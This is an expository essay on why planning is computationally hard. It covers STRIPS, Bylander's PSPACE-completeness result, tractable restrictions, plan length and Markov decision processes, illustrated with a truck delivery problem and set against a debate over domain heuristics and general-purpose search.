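# The computational hardness of planning and the case for domain heuristics over general search

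## Planning problems, general search and what "hard" means

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. A robot clearing a table, an airline rerouting its crews after a storm and a person fitting a shopping trip into a full day all face planning problems. Computer scientists have proved that planning in its general form is among the hardest problems they classify, but researchers disagree about what follows from this. Some conclude that an agent with limited computing power cannot run a general planner and must rely on rules suited to its environment. Others, following the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, reply that planners used in practice never attempt the general problem. In their view, these planners avoid most of the difficulty by approximating, accepting a plan that is good enough, or exploiting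 the structure of the particular case.

### A delivery problem

One truck must deliver ten packages among ten locations, with a direct road between every two. The packages start at various locations, and each has a destination. The truck can drive between locations, load a package at its current location, and unload a package it carries. It has room for all ten packages.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which here means where the truck and each package are. An action turns one state into another, provided its conditions hold (the truck cannot load a package that is across town). A goal is a condition that some states meet, such as "every package is at its destination", which leaves open where the truck ends up. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that meets the goal. The planner predicts the effects of actions without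 carrying them out, using a world model that describes which actions are possible in each state and what each one does.

A dispatcher can solve this without search by having the driver go to each package in turn, load it, drive to its destination and unload it. This delivers every package in at most forty actions. The procedure is a domain heuristic, a rule for acting that works in one kind of environment but may not work in others. A small change can make it fail. Suppose that roads lead into location 7 but none lead out, and that one package must be brought there from somewhere else. A driver following the rule could deliver that package first, leaving the truck stuck and the other nine packages undelivered. A planner whose world model records that no roads leave location 7 can find a plan that goes there last.

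Researchers also use the word "heuristic" for a heuristic function, which estimates how far a state is from the goal, for example in number of actions. A search uses these estimates to rank which states to explore first, whereas a domain heuristic picks the action directly. In the delivery problem, one can count two actions (a load and an unload) for each package waiting in the wrong place and one action for each package in the truck. With all ten packages waiting in the wrong place, the estimate is 20. That is too low because it ignores the driving, but it still gives a planner a reason to explore a state with an estimate of 6 before one with an estimate of 18.

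The dispute is mostly about embedded agents. An embedded agent is part of the world it plans in, is far smaller than that world, and must act while it thinks. A program that solves the delivery problem on an office computer has a much easier task because it is outside the delivery world, has a complete model of it, and can run all night. The driver has a partial model at best and must make decisions while traffic keeps moving.

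### General-purpose search

General-purpose search is the alternative to a stock of domain heuristics. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) defined it as any process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that reaches the goal or scores well on it. The definition specifies the input and output but not how the process works. It also covers only planning. A general problem-solver would also need to gather information, build the world model and carry out the plan.

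Few plans are made by generating whole candidates and throwing out the bad ones, but Wentworth wrote the post because people kept picturing search that way. Even textbook algorithms do something cleverer. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, the path-finding algorithm A* finds routes from Los Angeles to places on the way, such as Sacramento or Portland, rather than producing thousands of complete routes and comparing them. It uses a heuristic function to decide which of these partial routes to extend.

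This works because the procedure is retargetable, meaning that it can be given a different goal. The same code that takes Los Angeles and Seattle as its endpoints will take Los Angeles and Sacramento. A search process can therefore call itself on its own subproblems, which johnswentworth treated as one of its main advantages over a procedure with a single goal built in. In the comments, Leon Lang asked how the subproblems get solved, if not by trying out candidates. The answer was that trying candidates is fine once a subproblem is small. The method scales very badly with the number of dimensions, so most of the work is in reducing the big problem to small ones.

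Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, found the definition too wide because it seems to include matrix inversion, a fixed calculation that solves every problem of a certain statistical kind without comparing options. That is a fair objection to the word "search", but it matters less for the question of whether a limited agent can plan, which depends on whether the agent can produce plans for goals it has not met before, by whatever method.

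More importantly, johnswentworth conceded in the post that a general-purpose search need not solve every problem, or even every problem that has a short statement. He granted that solving all of those would be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast solution. He required only that the search solve a broad range of problems, ideally in some realistic environment. The hardness theorems concern the full range, so much of the dispute is about how much of that range a limited agent needs to cover, and how much it can.

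### Explicit and compact descriptions

The size of the delivery problem's description depends heavily on how it is written. The truck can be at any of 10 locations, and each of the 10 packages can be at any of those locations or in the truck, so there are 10 × 11^10 states, or about 2.6 × 10^11. An explicit description lists every state and has an arrow for every action that leads from one state to another, nearly three trillion in all. A compact description fits on a page, with 120 true-or-false variables (ten for the truck's position and eleven for each package), their starting values, the goal, and three rules for driving, loading and unloading.

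Planning is easy when the planner has an explicit description of every state and the transitions between them. Breadth-first search starts at the initial state and marks every state one action away, then every state two actions away, until a marked state meets the goal. It handles each state and each transition at most once. As Helmert (2009) told students in a lecture, *Principles of AI Planning*, planning takes time polynomial in the size of the full state space. But the planner receives only a compact description of the problem, and the state space can be exponentially larger than that description.

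Search time grows very quickly with the number of packages. A computer that examines a million states a second would get through the ten-package problem in about three days. Ten more packages would add a few lines to the problem description, but the same computer would then need more than 200 million years.

The same is true of ordinary numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of a 60-digit binary numeral, which takes a few seconds to write but denotes a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Looking for a number's factors by trying every smaller number takes time proportional to the number itself, and so exponential in the length of the numeral. Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers in a number of steps proportional only to the number of digits, so it is fast even for numbers this large.

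The delivery problem also has a huge state space, with 260 billion states, yet the dispatcher's rule produces a plan of forty actions. A shortcut can exist even when there are too many states to list, so a claim that planning is hard has to be about whether shortcuts exist.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists define difficulty for a whole family of problems rather than a single one, because a program could solve any one delivery problem by storing its answer and printing it. The family here might be all planning problems with compact descriptions, of every size. For an algorithm that handles the family, let *t*(*n*) be the largest number of steps it takes on any input of length *n*. This is the algorithm's worst-case running time, and it covers even contrived inputs that would never arise in real deliveries.

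Problems are usually classed as easy or hard by whether the time needed to solve them grows polynomially or exponentially. An algorithm counts as efficient if *t*(*n*) stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million and 2^*n* is about 10^30. This standard can mislead in extreme cases. Aaronson (2017), in the survey *P ?= NP*, conceded that 1.0000001^*n* steps are preferable to *n*^1000 for any realistic input. He defended the standard partly on empirical grounds, because such running times seldom arise in problems people care about. He also gave the mathematical reasons that a fixed number of polynomial-time steps, each feeding the next, form another polynomial-time algorithm, and that whether an algorithm counts as efficient does not depend on the make of computer.

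Theorists use reductions to compare two families of problems. A reduction is a fast translation that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. If B has an efficient algorithm, then so does A, because one can translate any instance of A and run B's algorithm on the result. In Helmert's example from planning, A is the question of whether a plan exists, and B is the question of whether a plan of at most *K* actions exists. With *n* true-or-false variables, there are at most 2^*n* states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, since cutting out the loop would shorten it, so it has at most 2^*n* − 1 actions. A can therefore be translated into B by keeping the problem as it is and setting *K* to 2^*n* − 1. That number is vast, but it takes only *n* digits to write in binary, so the translation is fast. B is therefore at least as hard as A.

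Four classes of yes-or-no problems matter for planning. P contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, "Is there a round trip through these towns of at most this length?" is in NP because the trip itself is the certificate. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This limit still permits very long computations because memory can be reused. EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in exponential time, such as whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an *n* × *n* board.

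A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. An efficient algorithm for one complete problem would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in the class. The round-trip question is NP-complete. Finding a plan from a compact description is PSPACE-complete, as the next section explains.

Particular large instances can still be solved. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* retells how Keld Helsgaun found a round trip of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so the possible saving was below a hundredth of one percent. The proof that Helsgaun's trip was the shortest was not finished until May 2004, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine. A dispatcher would have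 had no practical reason to wait for that proof before using the route.

People who distrust worst-case theorems often argue from cases like this that heuristics nearly always find something good enough. Aaronson accepted that they sometimes do, but pointed out that cryptography depends on problems where they fail. He also suspected that experience makes heuristics look more successful than they are, because nobody attempts searches known to be hopeless. Still, he was clear that hardness doesn't prevent machines from outdoing people. They wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly, and their heuristics could be imperfect as long as they were better than the imperfect ones humans evolved.

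### What is proved and what is open

P lies within NP, NP within PSPACE, and PSPACE within EXP. NP lies within PSPACE because an algorithm can try every possible certificate in turn and reuse the same memory for each. PSPACE lies within EXP because a computer with a polynomial amount of memory has only exponentially many configurations, and if it ever repeats one, it will loop forever.

P and EXP are different. The proof uses a machine that takes the text of a program as input, runs the program on that text for up to 2^*n* steps, and then gives the opposite answer. This machine works in exponential time, but no polynomial-time program can match it on every input, because the machine gives the opposite answer to each such program when its input is that program's own text (padded with idle lines, if necessary, so that 2^*n* steps are enough for the program to finish). At least one of the three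 inclusions between P and EXP must therefore be strict, but nobody has proved which.

As of early December 2026, no one had settled whether P equals NP. Nearly all theorists expect that it does not, but a proof would have to rule out infinitely many possible fast algorithms, including absurd ones. Lance Fortnow's example, in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), is a program that decides whether a network contains a group of *k* mutually linked nodes by comparing two eigenvalues of its matrix. The program does not work, but a proof must still exclude it. Fortnow did not expect a human or machine to find a proof within his lifetime.

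Some researchers have since become more optimistic about resolving P versus NP. In October AI systems disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so P ≠ NP could still be true. In November OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP and VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for computing polynomials by arithmetic, are different. That does not settle P versus NP either, but Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Another of OpenAI's November papers proved that checking whether all the entries in a list are different requires Boolean circuits that grow faster than linearly with the list's length, which no earlier bound of this kind had shown. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University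 put the chance of an eventual answer to P versus NP at perhaps 5%, up from 1% the day before.

Whether planning can be solved in polynomial time depends on whether P equals PSPACE, which is also an open question. Williams (2025) made the best recent progress in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proving that a standard model of a computer can redo any computation of *t* steps with only about √(*t* log *t*) cells of memory. This implies that some problems solvable in memory proportional to *n* require nearly *n*² steps. Separating P from PSPACE would require proving that some such problem takes more steps than any fixed power of *n*, which is still a long way off.

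The claim that planning is hard therefore rests on the unproved assumption that P ≠ PSPACE, which is safer than assuming P ≠ NP. Because PSPACE contains NP, a proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE. But even if P turned out to equal NP, which few researchers expect, planning might still have no efficient algorithm.

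## Why finding a plan is hard even in a fully known world

The truck and its ten packages make up a fully known world. The planner knows where everything is at the start, every action has exactly the effects the world model predicts, and nothing moves unless the planner moves it. Planning is still PSPACE-complete under these conditions, even when problems are described in a very simple language.

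### STRIPS

STRIPS is a language for stating planning problems, named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Fikes and Nilsson described in 1971. In STRIPS, a state is a list of facts, each true or false. An operator is an action defined by its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can act, the facts it adds (makes true), and the facts it deletes (makes false). All other facts stay the same. A STRIPS problem consists of the facts, the operators, the facts that hold at the start, and a goal, which requires certain facts to be true or false at the end.

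In the delivery problem, driving from location 3 to location 7 has the precondition "truck at 3". It adds "truck at 7" and deletes "truck at 3". Loading package 5 at location 3 requires "truck at 3" and "package 5 at 3", adds "package 5 in truck" and deletes "package 5 at 3". Writing out the rules for driving, loading and unloading for every location and package gives 90, 100 and 100 operators respectively, and the一problem has 120 facts in total. Some versions of STRIPS also allow negative preconditions, which require a fact to be false.

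### Bylander's theorem

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. Any valid plan makes the answer "yes", even one a million times longer than necessary.

One half of the proof shows that a polynomial amount of memory is enough. With *n* facts, a plan may need as many as 2^*n* − 1 actions, far too many to store, but an algorithm can check a plan without storing it. In the version that Helmert and Röger (2025) teach in their course *Planning and Optimization*, the algorithm stores only the current state and a countdown. It repeatedly guesses an action, checks the preconditions, updates the state and lowers the countdown until the goal holds or the countdown runs out. The state takes *n* bits and the countdown about *n* more.

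Real computers cannot guess correctly, but Savitch's theorem shows that squaring the memory removes the need to guess. Bylander described how this works for planning. To find out whether some plan of at most *N* actions leads from state *S* to state *T*, the computer goes through every possible halfway state *M*. For each one, it checks whether at most *N*/2 actions can lead from *S* to *M*, and at most *N*/2 from *M* to *T*. It splits those checks in the same way until only single actions are left. Halving 2^*n* down to 1 takes *n* rounds, so the computer never has to store more than about *n* halfway states at once, and it reuses the memory for each new *M*. For the 120 facts of the delivery problem, ten kilobytes of memory would be enough, but the number of steps could have more than four thousand digits.

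The other half of the proof shows that planning is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. It uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has an internal state, a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, and a head positioned over one cell. Its transition rules have the form "in internal state *q*, on reading symbol *a*, write *b*, move one cell to the right and switch to internal state *r*". The machine accepts its input if it reaches an accepting state. Suppose it uses at most *m* cells, where *m* is polynomial in the length of the input.

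Turning this machine into a STRIPS problem requires a fact for each internal state ("the machine is in *q*"), each head position ("the head is at cell *i*"), and each symbol in each cell ("cell *i* holds *a*"). Every transition rule yields one operator per cell. For the rule above and cell *i*, the operator's preconditions are that the machine is in *q*, the head is at cell *i*, and cell *i* holds *a*. The operator deletes those three facts and adds that the machine is in *r*, the head is at cell *i* + 1, and cell *i* holds *b*. The starting facts describe the machine with its input on the tape, and the goal is the accepting state. A machine with 50 rules and 1,000 cells yields 50,000 operators, which a program can write out quickly. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts, so a fast planner could be used to decide every problem in PSPACE quickly.

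The planner never has to choose between actions in a problem built this way. The machine's rules determine its next step, so at most one operator applies in each state, and the plan is a record of the computation. But the computation can be exponentially long, and nobody knows a general way to find out how it ends without running it.

The actions can also be simple. Bylander's own encoding uses three operators for each rule and cell. The first combines the internal state, head position and symbol into a single fact, the second changes the symbol, and the third moves the head. Each operator has at most two preconditions and changes at most two facts.

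The theorem covers any planner that answers correctly on every problem, and Bylander pointed out that it applies whether the planner is hierarchical, reactive or based on stored cases. Translating planning into another problem doesn't help either. Some planners turn a planning problem into a logical formula and ask whether any assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies it, which is a question in NP. But if NP and PSPACE differ, no polynomial-time translation of this kind can work for all of planning. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) explain in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* that either the translation is not polynomial or the planner has solved a different problem, such as whether there is a plan below some modest length.

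### Long plans and hard choices

A binary counter shows how a short description can force a very long plan. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2014) builds one from *n* facts, one per bit, and *n* operators. Operator *a*ᵢ applies when bit *i* is 0 and all lower bits are 1. It sets bit *i* to 1 and the lower bits to 0, as in carrying a digit when adding by hand. With three bits, the plan *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₁, *a*₃, *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₁ counts from 000 through 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 and 110 to 111.

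If the goal is for every bit to be 1, the only plan goes through every number on the way and has 2^*n* − 1 steps. For *n* = 40, that is about 1.1 trillion steps. At a million actions a second, carrying out the plan would take almost 13 days.

But this plan requires no search, because only one operator applies at each step. It can also be easy to tell whether such a plan exists. Jonsson and Bäckström's *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation* describes a class of problems, including a variant of the counter, for which a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a plan exists. The shortest plan can have 2^*n* − 1 steps, so no planner can write it out in polynomial time, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

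Naming repeated sequences can shorten the plan. Let *M*₁ be *a*₁, let *M*₂ be *M*₁ *a*₂ *M*₁, let *M*₃ be *M*₂ *a*₃ *M*₂, and so on. Forty such lines describe all 1.1 trillion steps. But Bäckström and Jonsson proved that some problems have no compact plan of this kind. They also gave evidence that no algorithm can supply every solvable problem with a compact plan, in any format, from which an agent could efficiently read off its actions. They cite an earlier result that reactive plans, which tell the agent what to do in each state instead of listing a sequence of actions, cannot in general be compact, quick to use and correct all at once. A small set of fast rules that replaces planning will therefore fail in some worlds.

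Other problems have short plans that are hard to find. Bylander's example comes from 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false to satisfy a list of clauses, such as "*u*₁ is true or *u*₄ is false or *u*₉ is true". In the planning version, some operators set a variable to true or false, and others mark a clause as satisfied once the choices satisfy it. No operator deletes anything, so every choice is final. With 40 variables and 160 clauses, a plan needs at most 200 steps. But there are about 1.1 trillion ways to set the variables, as many as the counter has states, and every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case.

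PSPACE-completeness does not distinguish between these two sources of difficulty. Bäckström and Jonsson separated them in 2011 by changing how the problem is written down. When the question is whether a plan of at most *L* steps exists, people normally write *L* in binary, in which a trillion takes 40 digits. Bäckström and Jonsson wrote it as a row of *L* ones, a technique called padding. A planner looking for a trillion-step plan then has an input of a trillion symbols, so it can take correspondingly more time and still count as efficient.

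With padding, the counter becomes easy because the planner has time to follow the chain to its end. Planning as a whole becomes NP-complete. It is in NP because a plan is no longer large compared with the input, so it can serve as a certificate that an algorithm checks step by step. It is still NP-hard because it includes problems like the 3-SAT example. Bäckström and Jonsson suggested that the padded result is more relevant for moderately long plans.

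A limited agent has no use for a plan with a trillion steps because it could never carry it out. If it needs only plans of reasonable length, its problem is NP-complete, and the problem's hardness rests on P ≠ NP rather than the safer assumption that P ≠ PSPACE. Limiting the search to very short plans doesn't fully remove the difficulty. The delivery problem has 290 operators, which give about 4 × 10^24 sequences of ten actions, although most are impossible to carry out. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, by Bäckström and Jonsson, reviews results suggesting that, in general, no algorithm for finding shortest plans can avoid a running time in which the problem's size is raised to a power that grows with the plan's length.

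Under the padded analysis, planning also gets harder as the actions do, whereas under the ordinary analysis it stays PSPACE-complete even if working out the effects of one action is itself PSPACE-complete. For example, if the planner must solve an NP-complete scheduling problem to tell whether an action is possible, planning with padding moves one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

The difference between NP-complete and PSPACE-complete may matter less for running time than the names suggest. Bäckström and Jonsson proved that for most natural classes of STRIPS problems, even finding an optimal plan takes little more than 2^*n* steps, roughly the number of states. They also argued that none of the NP-hard cases on Bylander's list could be solved in subexponential time, but that argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been disproved. In *ETH is Dead, Long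 Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues showed that a weaker, still plausible hypothesis supports slightly weaker bounds. The change makes no difference to anyone building a planner, because the new subexponential algorithms gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026).

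### Which restrictions make planning easier

Bylander then asked how much one has to simplify the operators before planning becomes easy. The table combines his results with a few from *On the Complexity of Domain-Independent Planning*, by Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian. An "effect" is one added or deleted fact, and a positive precondition requires a fact to be true.

| What the operators may contain | Is there any plan? | Is there a plan of at most *k* steps? |
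|---|---|---|
| No limits | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two positive preconditions, two effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any preconditions, one effect | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One precondition, any effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any preconditions, no deletions | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Positive preconditions, no deletions | Polynomial | NP-complete |
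| Positive preconditions, one effect | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| No preconditions, any effects | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| One precondition, any effects, a fixed number of goals | Polynomial | Polynomial |

Deletions make very long plans possible. If operators only add facts, each useful action makes at least one more fact true, so a plan needs at most *n* steps and the problem is in NP. It can still be hard, because adding a fact may block an operator that requires the fact to be false, as in the 3-SAT example. If all preconditions are also positive, applying one operator never blocks another, so the planner can apply every operator it can until no new facts become true, then check whether the goal holds. Finding a short plan is still hard, because the planner has to work out which of those operators it can leave out.

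The other polynomial cases need different methods. When operators have only positive preconditions and one effect each, any plan can be reordered to put all the additions before all the deletions, so the planner only has to find a suitable state in between. When operators have no preconditions, the planner can work backward from the goal, choosing at each step an action that does not undo any remaining goal. When each operator has one precondition, a goal never splits into several subgoals, so a planner working backward from *g* goals never tracks more than *g* facts at once and has only about *n*^*g* combinations to examine.

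The case with positive preconditions and one effect includes the blocks world, a classic test problem in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Moving a block usually has three preconditions and three effects, but Bylander rewrote the problem to fit this case by using facts of the form "block *i* is not on block *j*" and making every move go to or from the table. His general algorithm then amounts to putting every block on the table and building the required stacks from the bottom up. This method is simple and always works, like the dispatcher's rule for deliveries. If blocks can also move directly from one stack to another, finding the shortest plan is NP-complete.

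A problem can therefore be easy even though its usual description falls into a hard row of the table, which classifies descriptions rather than problems. A planner that starts with an unhelpful description may not detect that a better one exists.

Bylander called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". Interesting domains need operators with several preconditions that both add and delete facts, so a language restricted enough to guarantee fast planning would be too weak to describe them. He suggested studying average cases and the structure of whole problems instead. He also guessed that research on general-purpose planning would become the study of many special kinds of planning problem, each with its own technique, and that people would then encode these techniques in a general-purpose planner. Such a planner would rely mostly on domain-specific methods but keep a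 common language for stating problems.

### One precondition and one effect

Planning remains PSPACE-complete even when operators have a single effect and two preconditions. *Limitations of Acyclic Causal Graphs for Planning* (Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw, 2013) proves this with operators that behave like nested loops in a computer program, forcing any plan to run through every combination of values for a set of variables. Bylander had left open the case of a single effect and a small fixed number of preconditions, and speculated that such problems would be easier than PSPACE-complete ones.

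Planning is NP-hard when each action has one precondition and one effect, but the exact complexity of this case was still open when Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*. They asked whether the shortest plan can ever be exponentially long. If its length is always polynomial, a plan can serve as a short certificate and the problem is NP-complete.

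It is difficult to force long plans with operators that have only one precondition and one effect. Each such operator changes something in a quarter of all states, so a set large enough to lead through many states also tends to create shortcuts between them. For small problems, Edelkamp and colleagues used a computer to search for the operators that make the shortest plan as long as possible. With four facts, the shortest plan can take 15 steps and visit all 16 states. With five facts the maximum is 29 steps, against a conceivable 31, and with six it is 39, against 63. The result for six facts took about two weeks of computing. With seven facts they found a problem whose shortest plan takes 50 steps, against a conceivable 127, but could not rule out a longer one. In some larger families of problems, plan length also grows only quadratically with the number of facts, reaching 176 steps with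 16 facts.

Edelkamp and colleagues think that the length is probably always polynomial, but the small cases are weak evidence for this. The nested loops of Jonsson and colleagues use seven facts for every variable they loop over, so an exhaustive search that stops at six or seven facts could easily miss a similar construction. The best general bound that Edelkamp and colleagues proved is also far from polynomial. For problems with at least 16 facts that meet a mild condition on the operators, a shortest plan does not visit at least a quarter of the states, which still allows exponential length. They also gave the problem to the language model DeepSeek, which produced an attempted proof that plans never need more than about *n*³ steps. It introduced some useful ideas, but their own example with four facts was a counterexample to one of its steps.

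### Operators with variables

People usually write three general delivery operators, such as "drive from *X* to *Y*", and let the planner fill in the locations, rather than writing out 290 separate ones. Erol and colleagues found that general operators can make planning much harder relative to the length of the description, because the description gets shorter while the problem stays the same size. A single relation with 20 arguments, each of which can be either of two objects, stands for over a million possible facts. The number of states is 2 to the power of that number, and the length of the shortest plan can be doubly exponential in the length of the description.

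For operators of this kind, deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Most of the restricted cases also move up by one exponential, so NP-complete problems become complete for nondeterministic exponential time, and polynomial ones become complete for exponential time (EXP). The hardness no longer depends on an unproved assumption, because EXPSPACE contains EXP, which is known to be larger than P. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm for this kind of planning can exist.

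Function symbols make planning harder still. A symbol such as "the box that contains *X*" can be applied repeatedly, so even one object yields infinitely many names and possible facts. With function symbols, planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm, however slow, gives the right answer in every case. David Chapman proved in 1987 that planning was undecidable in a language of his own, but he didn't isolate which of its features were responsible. In *When is Planning Decidable?*, Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian worked out conditions under which planning is and isn't decidable, and resolved a problem that Chapman had left open. Numerical variables, such as an amount of fuel, have a similar effect, and Helmert and Röger list planning with them as undecidable in most variants.

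An agent in a single environment, however, uses the same operators for every problem. A delivery firm always drives, loads and unloads, and only the places and packages change. Erol and colleagues showed that with a fixed set of general operators and no function symbols, planning is never harder than PSPACE. Each operator has a fixed number of blanks to fill with objects, so the number of specific operators grows only polynomially with their number. For some fixed sets, such as the blocks-world operators, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a plan exists. For others this problem is still PSPACE-complete, so specializing in a single domain does not guarantee that planning is easy.

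## What chance and hidden information add

So far, everything in the delivery problem has gone as planned. But on real roads, a mountain pass may be snowed in, and a package may not be at the depot listed in the paperwork. A fixed list of actions is not enough here, because what the driver should do next depends on what has already happened. The planner has to work out a response to each possible event, and sometimes also how much effort to spend finding out what the situation is.

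### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a planning problem in which actions have chance outcomes and the agent always sees the current state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and two functions. The transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) gives the expected immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that both functions depend only on the current state and action.

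A solution to an MDP is a policy, which gives an action for each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. If the process has no fixed end, that total could be infinite, so a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *γ*^*t*, where the discount factor *γ* is between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the expected total is the same if rewards keep their full size but the process has a probability of 1 − *γ* of ending at each step.

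Suppose the driver has one package left, worth a reward of 10 on delivery, and *γ* is 0.9. Each hour the driver can try the mountain pass, which gets the truck to its destination half the time and otherwise leaves it back where it started. The alternative is to drive to a village, which takes an hour, and from there take a valley road that never fails, which takes another. Let *V*(*s*) be the total discounted reward that the best policy can expect from state *s*. For every state, *V* satisfies the Bellman equation:

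*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *V*(*s′*) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states *s′*. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over chance. In the village the only action earns 10, so *V*(village) = 10. At the start, trying the pass is worth 5 + 0.45 × *V*(start), and going to the village is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A driver who keeps trying the pass can expect 5 ÷ 0.55, or about 9.09, so the pass is slightly better.

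Value iteration finds these numbers by working backward from a deadline. With one hour left, the pass is worth 5 and the village is worth nothing, so the driver should try the pass. With two hours left, the village is the better choice, at 9 against 7.25 for the pass. With three hours left, the pass is worth 9.05 and is better again, and it remains better with more time as its value rises toward 9.09. A driver with a deadline therefore needs a policy that depends on the time left. If there is no deadline, a single policy that doesn't depend on time is best from every starting state.

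A linear program gives the same answer in one calculation. It minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum of variables that must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Replacing each "max" in the Bellman equation with one inequality per action gives the inequalities, which here are *V*(start) ≥ 5 + 0.45 × *V*(start), *V*(start) ≥ 0.9 × *V*(village) and *V*(village) ≥ 10. Any numbers that satisfy all three are at least as large as the true values, so the numbers with the smallest sum are the true values. In general, there is one variable for each state and one inequality for each pair of a state and an action. Since linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, planning in an MDP takes time polynomial in the number of listed states.

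Chance makes planning somewhat harder even here. In 1987 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning in an MDP is P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in P. A computer with many processors is therefore unlikely to speed it up dramatically, though it can solve the versions without chance very fast.

Distant deadlines are a separate problem. Value iteration needs one round for each step before the deadline, and a deadline of 2^60 steps takes only a few symbols to write. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that planning for such deadlines is EXP-hard. The cause is the same as with the binary counter, where a short description specifies a very long process.

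### The linear-programming result of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released several results, including a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). The number of operations such an algorithm needs depends only on the number of variables and inequalities. Earlier methods were only weakly polynomial. For example, when the numbers in a linear program have more digits, each arithmetic operation takes more work, but the ellipsoid method, the first polynomial-time algorithm for the problem, may also need more operations (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

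The numbers in an MDP's linear program come from its probabilities, rewards and discount factor. The discount factor, *γ*, had been the difficult one. Kaelbling and colleagues give a bound on the number of rounds that value iteration needs, and it grows with 1/(1 − *γ*). If *γ* is 1 − 2^−50, it takes only fifty binary digits to write, but 1/(1 − *γ*) is about 10^15. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that strongly polynomial algorithms exist for any fixed discount factor, but with a bound that also gets worse as *γ* approaches 1. The number of operations in the new algorithm depends only on the number of states and actions, even when *γ* is close to 1.

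Kalai also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information. These games resemble MDPs in which an opponent trying to minimize the agent's reward chooses the action in some states.

None of this helps a planner that starts from a compact description, because the linear program can be too large to write down, however fast the method for solving it. If the ten-package delivery problem involved chance, its linear program would have a variable for each of 260 billion states, and adding ten more packages would multiply that number by 26 billion.

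### Chance in compact descriptions

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998) that, for compactly described MDPs, deciding whether some policy reaches the goal with a required probability is EXP-complete. Because P and EXP are known to differ, this problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Planning without chance is only PSPACE-complete, so ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm for it requires assuming that P and PSPACE differ.

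Chance makes this difference because a plan no longer follows a single path. The memory-saving algorithm for STRIPS could follow a plan while storing only the current state and a count of the steps left. A policy must specify an action for every state that chance might lead to, much as a chess player needs an answer to every reply, although chance outcomes are not chosen to defeat the policy.

Limiting plans to polynomially many steps makes planning without chance NP-complete, but planning with chance is still PSPACE-complete under that limit. Even when a valid plan exists, the agent may be unable to use it, because Littman and colleagues note that the only valid plans may take exponential space to write down. They therefore asked how hard it is to find plans that are small enough to write out.

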